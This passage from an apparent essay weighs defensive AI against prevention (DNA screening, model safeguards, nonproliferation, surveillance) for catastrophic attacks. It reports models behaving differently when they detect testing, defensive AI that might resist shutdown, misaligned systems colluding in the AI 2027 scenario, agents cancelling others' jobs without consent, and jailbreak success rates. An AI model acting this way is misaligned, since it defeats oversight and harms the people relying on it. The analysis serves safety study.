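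The polio vaccine and Welchia could spread by themselves, so nobody could recall them. CrowdStrike controlled its update centrally and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Central control was also the reason so many machines crashed at once. Kurzweil recommended similar control for replicators, which would have to fetch their instructions from a secure server. This would make a runaway defence easier to stop, but a mistake on the server could reach every copy.

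CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates out in stages. If it had first sent the faulty one to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But waiting delays new protection for the other 99%, which matters if an attack is already spreading.

### How defensive AI differs from a vaccine

A defence that relies on a capable AI system can also go wrong because of the system's own goals, which was not a concern with the polio vaccine, Welchia or the CrowdStrike software.

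| | Vaccine | Defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | None | May pursue aims its developers did not intend |
| Testing | Trials on people much like those who will receive it | Tests may differ from real use, and the system may notice the difference |
| Permission to act | Works in the body of the person who accepts it | Anything from suggesting a patch to shutting down other people's computers |
| Speed | No decision to approve after the injection | May have to act within seconds |
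| Recall | Health workers can stop giving it, though a live vaccine may keep spreading | Operators can switch it off, unless it resists or they have come to depend on it |
| Flaws shared with the threat | Usually few | Possibly the same training methods, or even the same underlying model |

The difference is clearest in testing. If 15,000 volunteers receive a vaccine and none has a particular severe reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 5,000, which is three divided by the number of volunteers. The calculation works because later patients' bodies will react much as the volunteers' did.

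An AI system could pass 15,000 tests and still fail when first needed, because an attacker will look for the situations in which it fails. The system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which Amodei reports Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Drexler's sealed laboratories would help with the problem of a clever attacker, but not with a defensive system that could detect it was in a laboratory. Amodei hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings, which might make defensive AI easier to inspect than a person.

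Fast attacks make it difficult for a person to approve defensive actions in time. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a 2003 study by Moore and colleagues, found that Slammer infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A defender who waited one minute for a person's approval in that early phase would have faced more than 100 times as many infected machines.

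But a system that acts without approval will also act on its mistakes. Suppose it examines a million harmless events and one real attack each day, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. It would shut down 100 unaffected machines for every one under attack. That might be tolerable if each shutdown lasted ten minutes and a person could reverse it, but not if the system wiped the machines or if one of them ran a ventilator.

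Much useful defensive AI doesn't need such authority. The models in Project Glasswing mostly found flaws and suggested repairs, and people decided what to do with the results. A flawed system of this kind might overlook bugs or write a bad patch, but its mistakes have to get past a reviewer before they take effect. The case for giving an AI more freedom is strongest when an attack moves too fast for human review, but a mistake would also spread furthest then.

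The last row of the table matters more than it may seem. Most vaccines contain nothing that could cause an outbreak, but the live polio vaccine closely resembles the virus it prevents, which is how it came to cause polio. Welchia likewise exploited the same flaw as Blaster. A defensive AI would probably resemble a hostile AI much more than an air filter resembles a virus.

### Good AI against bad AI

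Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, is the best-known advocate of using good AI to stop bad AI. He argues that if a malicious person can build a dangerous system, larger and better-funded groups of well-meaning people can build systems that specialise in stopping it. He compares these systems to the police, though on one reading of the comparison they would police only other AI systems, not people.

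In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio sees many flaws in the idea that good AIs would win because there are more good people. Good intentions in an owner don't guarantee good behaviour in the AI. A majority of good systems might also lose to a few bad ones that strike first, since the attacker can choose the attack that is hardest to defend against. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could prepare secretly while defenders didn't know they needed a cure. The fear of infecting one's own side, which restrains armies, would not restrain an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Bengio still thinks people should try to find countermeasures.

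These objections apply to two different situations, and the argument for good AI is much better in one than in the other.

Suppose first that every AI system does what its owner wants, and that a few owners want to commit mass murder. Then LeCun's point about numbers is strong, because most owners are not murderers, and governments and companies have far more computing power than the attackers. The attackers are also people, so the police can arrest them, and some may fear catching the disease they release. Defenders can also trust their own systems. Their biggest problem, as earlier sections described, is that a pathogen may do its damage before anyone can use those greater resources.

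If an AI system acts on goals of its own that nobody intended, counting good and bad owners is no longer informative. The danger then depends on whether AI systems go wrong separately or together. Amodei gives two reasons to fear that they would go wrong together: AI companies train and align their systems in broadly similar ways, and training is so expensive that nearly all systems may derive from a handful of models.

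Imagine 20 powerful AI systems, each with a 5% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned systems is one, whether or not the chances are independent. If they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one system is misaligned, but practically no chance that most are. Aligned systems would often have to counter misaligned ones, but would almost certainly outnumber them. If any hidden flaw would be common to all 20, there is a 95% chance that none is misaligned and a 5% chance that all are, which would leave no aligned system to counter them.

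Failures in different AI models are presumably neither fully shared nor fully independent. Different companies' models behave differently, so it would make sense to have one company's model monitor another's. But anyone who relies on a majority of good AIs has to explain why the failure that produced the bad one did not affect the rest. Amodei adds that even a small fraction of misaligned systems might win if they used a technology that favours attackers.

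### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the hopeful view more precise in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). He considered a world in which people with aligned AI control most of the resources and unaligned systems control the rest. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do about as successfully. If unaligned AI starts with 1% of the resources and makes money by inventing things, aligned AI can do the same, so the unaligned AI should end up with about 1% of the influence.

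Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail, beginning with the difficulty of alignment. If keeping AI aligned made it somewhat less productive, people's resources might grow by 40% a year while an unaligned AI's grew by 50%. Starting with 1% of resources, the unaligned AI would need about 67 years to catch up. If those rates were 100% and 200%, it would need only about 11 years. People can therefore tolerate a small loss of productivity if they use the time to make aligned AI as productive as unaligned AI.

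Destructive strategies are a more serious exception. If an AI with 1% of the resources can kill everyone, people can't protect themselves by doing the same with their 99%. Copying an AI's strategy works for farming, investing and research because those activities increase what people have. A threat to retaliate might help, but only against an attacker with something to lose. Christiano's assumption is about how power grows over time, so it gives little reassurance about a sudden attack.

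In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts much of the scenario's account of AI progress but objects that its defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with enough filters, lamps and sensors to protect the people inside. He is also more hopeful about cybersecurity than Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and wants people to have their own AI to protect them from manipulation.

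This is a good criticism of any forecast in which technology transforms everything except the defences. But it holds only if the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side. In the *AI 2027* ending, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and strike a deal, which is the kind of shared failure that worries Amodei. The buildings would also need filters installed before the attack, and the slow uptake of clean-air technology so far gives little reason to expect owners to hurry.

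However, Buterin's defences are mostly things like lamps and filters. If AI designs a better filter, engineers can test the filter without trusting the AI, and after that it does not matter whether the AI is still aligned. Defenders could get a good deal of protection this way without giving an AI the power to act against other systems.

### Must defenders obey the law?

Otto and SammyDMartin, who proposed the single domain theorem, point out another asymmetry. A hostile AI can break into computers, steal money and hire people under false pretences. A defensive AI that follows its owners' wishes has to stay within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. It generally can't enter somebody else's machine without permission, even to remove an intruder. Welchia did this, but it clogged networks and few of the people affected welcomed it.

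A defensive AI could resemble a private security company, the police, an army, an intelligence service or a sovereign power. An AI like a security company could protect only its customers. One like the police could act against a suspect system despite its owner's wishes, but usually only if that system was breaking the law, and only in its own country. Each step from security company to sovereign power gives the defender more freedom and makes it matter more whether the defender is aligned, and with whom.

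Obeying the law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, ask companies for access, speak to the public with some credibility and call on the authorities. Human police work under stricter rules than criminals do and still catch many of them. These advantages are strong against human criminals, who have homes and bank accounts, but weaker against software that can copy itself to a country where the police have no authority.

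The law can also let defenders change other people's machines without asking first. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without first asking the owners. This was roughly what Welchia's author had wanted to do, but with a warrant, a limited list of targets and an accountable agency. The operation came about six weeks after the attacks became public. Courts could presumably authorise some responses in advance so that an AI could act in seconds, but they would have to define the emergency very carefully.

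An AI might gain control by lawful means, such as trade and persuasion, and Otto and SammyDMartin note that nobody would then have legal grounds to stop it. They also expect that some owners may want their AI to take over, in which case an obedient AI would be the attacker. Bengio doubts that better laws would be enough, because a system smarter than the best legal team would probably find the loopholes. He is also unsure that people would get many chances to close them.

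### Would defensive AIs work together?

LeCun's police, Buterin's personal defenders and the system of watchers all require many AI systems to cooperate. Three studies from late 2026 suggest that this cooperation is not guaranteed, even when each system behaves well on its own.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set two incompatible goals: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight others.

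The teams of agents generally chose to save more money and miss more patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and one to five points for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

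Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. Agents in teams stuck to their assigned parts, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, but they explained the difference on the news task less well.

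Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's work. This is some evidence against designs that rely on agents all monitoring one another. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their results from teams building software may not apply to teams defending against an attack.

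Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that belong to different people, which is closer to a world where everyone has their own AI. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not.

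Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents based on some other companies' models instead cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Groups where this happened usually got better results. A defensive AI might have the same incentive, since overriding other people's systems could well be the quickest way to stop an attack.

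Clear rules helped separate agents work together. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that each tried to book an urgent appointment for one patient succeeded 70.5% of the time. After Paliskara and colleagues told them to insist on a same-day booking, act on what they heard from others and finish the booking before ending the call, they succeeded 95.3% of the time. A single agent serving every patient without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time. So separate agents can work well together if somebody has already worked out the right procedure, but an unfamiliar attack may not leave time to do that.

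Copies of one model can also hinder each other by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups running Gemini completed about five on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, which helped them make different choices. Giving all nine the same number made little difference. In a defence made up of identical copies, every copy might similarly go to the same place or overlook the same intruder.

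None of these experiments included an attacker, whose agents would also have trouble coordinating. But an attacker can put one agent in charge of all the others, as can a single company or government. Defending agents around the world have different owners, who would first have to agree on who was in charge.

### Handing over decisions

If one agent in charge works best, somebody has to decide how much power it gets. AI leaders argued publicly about a broader version of this question in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded by defending human control. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender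 their free will, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

The distinction is useful, but an active shield would fall on both sides of it. It would have to carry out tasks, such as disconnecting an infected computer, and also make decisions much closer to governing, such as which of the world's AI systems may keep running. Drexler wanted to build limits on the second kind of power into the machine itself. His example was a missile defence that would fire only at a massive launch, whichever side it came from, and would take no day-to-day orders from any general. Its owners could not easily turn such a system into a weapon, but its independence from orders would also prevent a general from calling it off.

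## How well does prevention work?

A society that doesn't want to depend on powerful defensive AI can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. But prevention, like defence, can be undone by a single failure. If several organisations hold a secret, one theft or careless publication can make it available to everybody.

Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous AI model, and that these chances are independent. Over three years, that makes 15 opportunities for a leak:

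P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^15 = 54%

If only one company had such a model, the chance would be 14%.

A leak can lead to catastrophe only if somebody uses what leaked. The danger also depends on how easily people can copy the leaked material. Someone who steals a model's parameters can give copies to anyone who asks, whereas a uranium thief can make only as many bombs as the stolen amount allows.

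### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) gives treaties some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but thinks humanity was also lucky. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough to make one. A physicist who discovered this could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the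 reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway.

A shortage of material can limit the harm when secrets leak. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya spent years on the project and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up in 2003. North Korea built a bomb, but it made its first one with plutonium from its own reactor.

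In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that enforcing these controls has required an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is so hard to do without.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992.

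Inspectors would have a harder job in biology than they do with uranium. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment, and an inspector would learn little from counting kilograms, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk.

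The convention may still have done some good. It gives scientists a reason to refuse such work and makes it harder for a government to recruit openly. But it is hard to know how many programmes it prevented, because any government that broke the convention would try to hide the fact.

### Choosing not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things mostly use only one. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but many scientists believe people will eventually be able to, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

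On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and supported their call with a 299-page technical report.

The scientists reasoned that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might escape many of the body's defences at once, because their molecules would fit those defences no better than a right hand fits a left-handed glove. They might also escape the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

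Defences looked inadequate against mirror bacteria. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat the world's wild plants and animals, and bacteria that survived in soil and water could keep causing infections. Masks and shelters are least suited to this kind of environmental threat. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in features meant to stop them from surviving outside a laboratory.

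Banning mirror life also looked like an unusually small sacrifice. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says it is not technically feasible at present, and cites scientists who think it is more than ten years away and would need extensive investment. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning, some of whom had once worked towards mirror life, believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. A ban on advanced AI, by contrast, would affect some of the world's largest companies and more than a billion users.

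Some researchers object to a moratorium long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible. Others worry that it could hinder useful work on individual mirror molecules. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response, which could make them good drugs. *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses a Nature commentary on whether research on mirror molecules should stop, written by Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes them. It appeared shortly before scientists were due to meet in Manchester to discuss what limits to set on research.

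Deciding how far to restrict the technologies that lead to a mirror organism is harder than deciding whether to create one. A ban on the final step alone would let people develop nearly everything needed for it, while a ban on all mirror molecules would sacrifice medicines to prevent something that may never happen. Evans, Callender and colleagues had been discussing the ethics of this research for about five years when they published *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025), which calls for a more nuanced public conversation about the benefits and risks of the earlier technologies.

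Most decisions since the warning have favoured restraint. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could be a first step towards stronger government action.

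These steps should work reasonably well while the research needs large grants and rare skills. They would not stop a government that wanted to proceed in secret, as the Soviet Union did, and they will weaken if the work gets easier. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect it. Detection could help enforce a ban but would not provide a treatment.

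### Screening DNA orders

Researchers often order custom-made DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening blocks a step in an attack, whether the attacker got help from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

Much of this screening began as a voluntary industry effort, and the rules have been unsettled. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

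Screening is a weakest-link defence when only some companies do it, because a customer refused by one company can go to another that doesn't screen. Careful companies also pay for checks that their competitors can avoid. Both problems are good arguments for a legal requirement, preferably one that covers many countries.

Audits have found gaps in the screening. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in Science that widely used screening software missed some sequences it should have flagged. They had told the developers before publishing, and after the developers released fixes, the tools caught about 97% of the sequences that most needed flagging. Security experts handle software flaws in much the same way. The approach worked here because only a few developers had to update their products.

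Screening with a 3% miss rate could greatly reduce the chance of a successful attack if the attacker must also complete several other difficult steps, though that rate would be alarming if screening were the only obstacle. A suspicious order may also give the police an early warning if the company reports it.

Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticize most attempts to restrict AI, want better screening. They call it resilience because it doesn't restrict AI companies. By the definitions used here it is prevention, since it keeps dangerous material away from attackers. Part of the dispute over AI nonproliferation is therefore about whether to block attackers at the AI model or at a later step.

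### Safeguards on AI models

Companies train their AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic researchers tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), using 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

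The filters made the model about 24% more expensive to run and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Costs have since fallen. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. He worries that competitors will skip the filters to save money.

At a 4.4% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt also carried a 20% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned would be only about 18%. A ban is permanent only if the company knows who its customers are, which is one argument for checking identities.

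Safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to ask. Hugging Face had this problem while investigating its own break-in, and virologists may too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests giving verified researchers fuller access while keeping strict limits on new, anonymous accounts. This would help university laboratories more than independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

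None of this works well on an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards and no company is there to ban them. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on fairly small models by filtering out text related to biological threats. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities, and the filtered models were far harder to teach the missing material than models with more conventional safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

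Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so removing the data reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

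Data removal may be better suited to biology than to hacking. A model that learns to write and repair ordinary software learns much of what a hacker needs, whereas detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is more specialised. But a biology model without that knowledge would be less useful to vaccine developers.

### Government control of releases

In 2026 the US government began to influence which models companies could release, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

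On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice, though Congress had not passed a law to create one.

The withdrawal showed that a government can almost immediately stop a company from offering a closed model. It lasted only 19 days, whereas open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months. A longer suspension could give defenders more time to prepare, but any defenders who were using the model would lose access to it.

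The same power is much less effective against a model that anyone can download. The United States could stop American companies from offering Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could not recall the copies people already have. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well officials use their power over closed models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

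### Is AI nonproliferation worth the cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people should share a technology widely if it favours defence, but limit its spread if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group, because cures and software repairs take so long to arrive.

Their plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, by licensing sales, inspecting data centres and perhaps requiring chips to confirm which country they are in. AI companies would protect their models' parameters from theft. They would also put safeguards on models available to the public, and legal liability for serious misuse would give them a reason to keep improving those safeguards.

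Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model and employees from leaking one on principle. They don't aim to keep out the most capable governments, because they think that would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also propose an international agreement against publishing the parameters of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because the parameters couldn't be withdrawn once published.

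Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Like Toner, they expect restrictions to become harsher as training gets cheaper.

They also fear that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If the rules left only a few companies with powerful models, many products would depend on the same model, and a flaw in it could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers that all ran Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models' safety. A society that had relied on restrictions might have neglected its other defences by the time a model leaked.

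Their 2026 essay asks supporters of strong controls where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers may travel. The essay calls a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Clinton administration tried to control encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

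Kapoor and Narayanan wrote this while the June executive order was still a rumour, and they considered the rumoured version fairly mild. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models soon afterwards went further than a voluntary test and involved no new legislation. It is some evidence for their warning about escalation, although the government reversed the decision within three weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with encryption is less convincing for biology. Encryption did harm mainly by helping criminals hide, and its benefits to everyone else were enormous. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen might contribute directly to millions of deaths. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information about biological weapons is already available online, and they would rely instead on blocking the later steps in making a weapon. Their reply is strong if those blocks work, but DNA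 screening, which is one of them, still has gaps.

Controlling chips may not keep a fixed, dangerous level of skill out of reach, because the computing power needed to reach that level keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues support the chip plan with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its performance, but this only shows why chips matter for reaching the frontier.

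Both sides want more resilience, and their views on restrictions partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and want governments to use the time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. The two sides disagree about whether governments would use the time gained from restrictions to build resilience or treat the restrictions as an excuse not to build it.

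Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for why governments might prefer restrictions. A president can order a few companies to do something, but helping every hospital and school defend itself takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restrictions can also feel morally satisfying, because most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

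In his paper, Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology were so destructive and so easy to use that neither defences nor ordinary controls could cope. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

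The danger comes partly from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 such people exist, and that it would take somewhere between one and 10,000 of them to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent the devastation only if it took more than 5,000 of them, which has about a 7.5% chance of being true. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

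If even one attacker could cause a catastrophe, a government would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of global output.

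He adds that governments might have to build such a system before they knew they needed it, because it would take years to set up, while a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse the research could create the danger within days. Strong surveillance in one country would not stop an attacker working in another, so some of these threats would also require effective global governance.

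Bostrom writes that the paper does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers, though critics often read it as a recommendation. He warns that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to be different. He also warns that if the wrong group captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show that a better system was possible.

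Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that this way of thinking leads to global surveillance and to policing people before they have done anything. They also question who would decide what humanity needs protection from, and fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name, much as powerful countries have done before.

Surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who would like to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and even a small effect is worrying because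 an attacker needs to succeed only once.

False alarms are another problem. A European system that screens air passengers would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). If 50 of the passengers were terrorists and the system caught them all, it would flag 10,000 innocent people for each terrorist. A system that watched eight billion people and raised one false alarm per person every ten years would raise more than two million a day.

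The harm from these mistakes depends on how the authorities respond. In Bostrom's example, most false alarms might end with a brief call from an officer. But he also considers locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could mean imprisoning nearly 100 innocent people for every real plotter. He thinks the public would probably support this after attacks had destroyed a few major cities.

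Other critics doubt that such a system would be necessary. Tabarrok argues in comments on his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and that a government with total surveillance might not use it to stop one. One reader replied that Bostrom's scenario assumes these protections have failed, since otherwise the technology would not be a black ball. Another pointed out that inventing a protection doesn't make anyone safe until people have it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the premise that small groups are becoming more destructive. He says he has yet to see data showing such a trend and warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases.

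Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, but a trend might not give much warning of a sudden discovery. The hypothesis may be true of some future technology but not of any that people can foresee. It is therefore a poor reason to watch everybody now, though a better one to look for narrower measures that would leave most people alone.

Bostrom suggests several preventive measures for biology. Governments could require background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Such measures work best while a dangerous technique still requires special equipment and training, a period that Bostrom thinks might last several years.

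## How do defence and prevention work together?

Background checks, DNA screening and limits on AI models will stop some attackers but not all. Defences can then contain some of the attacks that get through. Together, prevention and defence can do far better than either alone, as long as whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the other.

### Two imperfect layers

Suppose a society faces 100 attempts at a catastrophic attack over ten years, each with a 5% chance of success. By the formula for repeated attempts, at least one catastrophe is 99% likely. Prevention could stop 90 of the attempts before they begin. Defence could contain 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which would lower each attempt's chance of success to 1%.

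| Chance of at least one catastrophe | No defence | Defence contains 80% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 99% | 63% |
| Prevention stops 90 attempts | 40% | 10% |

The effects of prevention and defence multiply because defence works on whatever prevention lets through. With no protection, the society should expect five catastrophes. Prevention stops 90% of attacks and defence stops 80% of the rest, so only 2% succeed and the expected number of catastrophes falls to 0.1. A single layer would have to stop 98% of attacks to do as well, and building a second mediocre layer may be much easier than raising the first from 90% to 98%.

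The table assumes that prevention stops skilled and unskilled attackers equally often, which is optimistic. Suppose ten attempts come from skilled groups with a 23% chance of success each, and the other 90 have a 3% chance each, so the average is still 5%. If prevention stops only the 90 unskilled attempts, the two layers leave a 38% risk instead of 10%. Counting foiled plots would not reveal the difference, because the number is the same in both cases.

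### When both layers fail at once

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single problem that disables several safeguards. If there is a one in ten chance that something knocks out both layers for the whole decade, the risk nearly doubles:

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 9.6% = 18.5%

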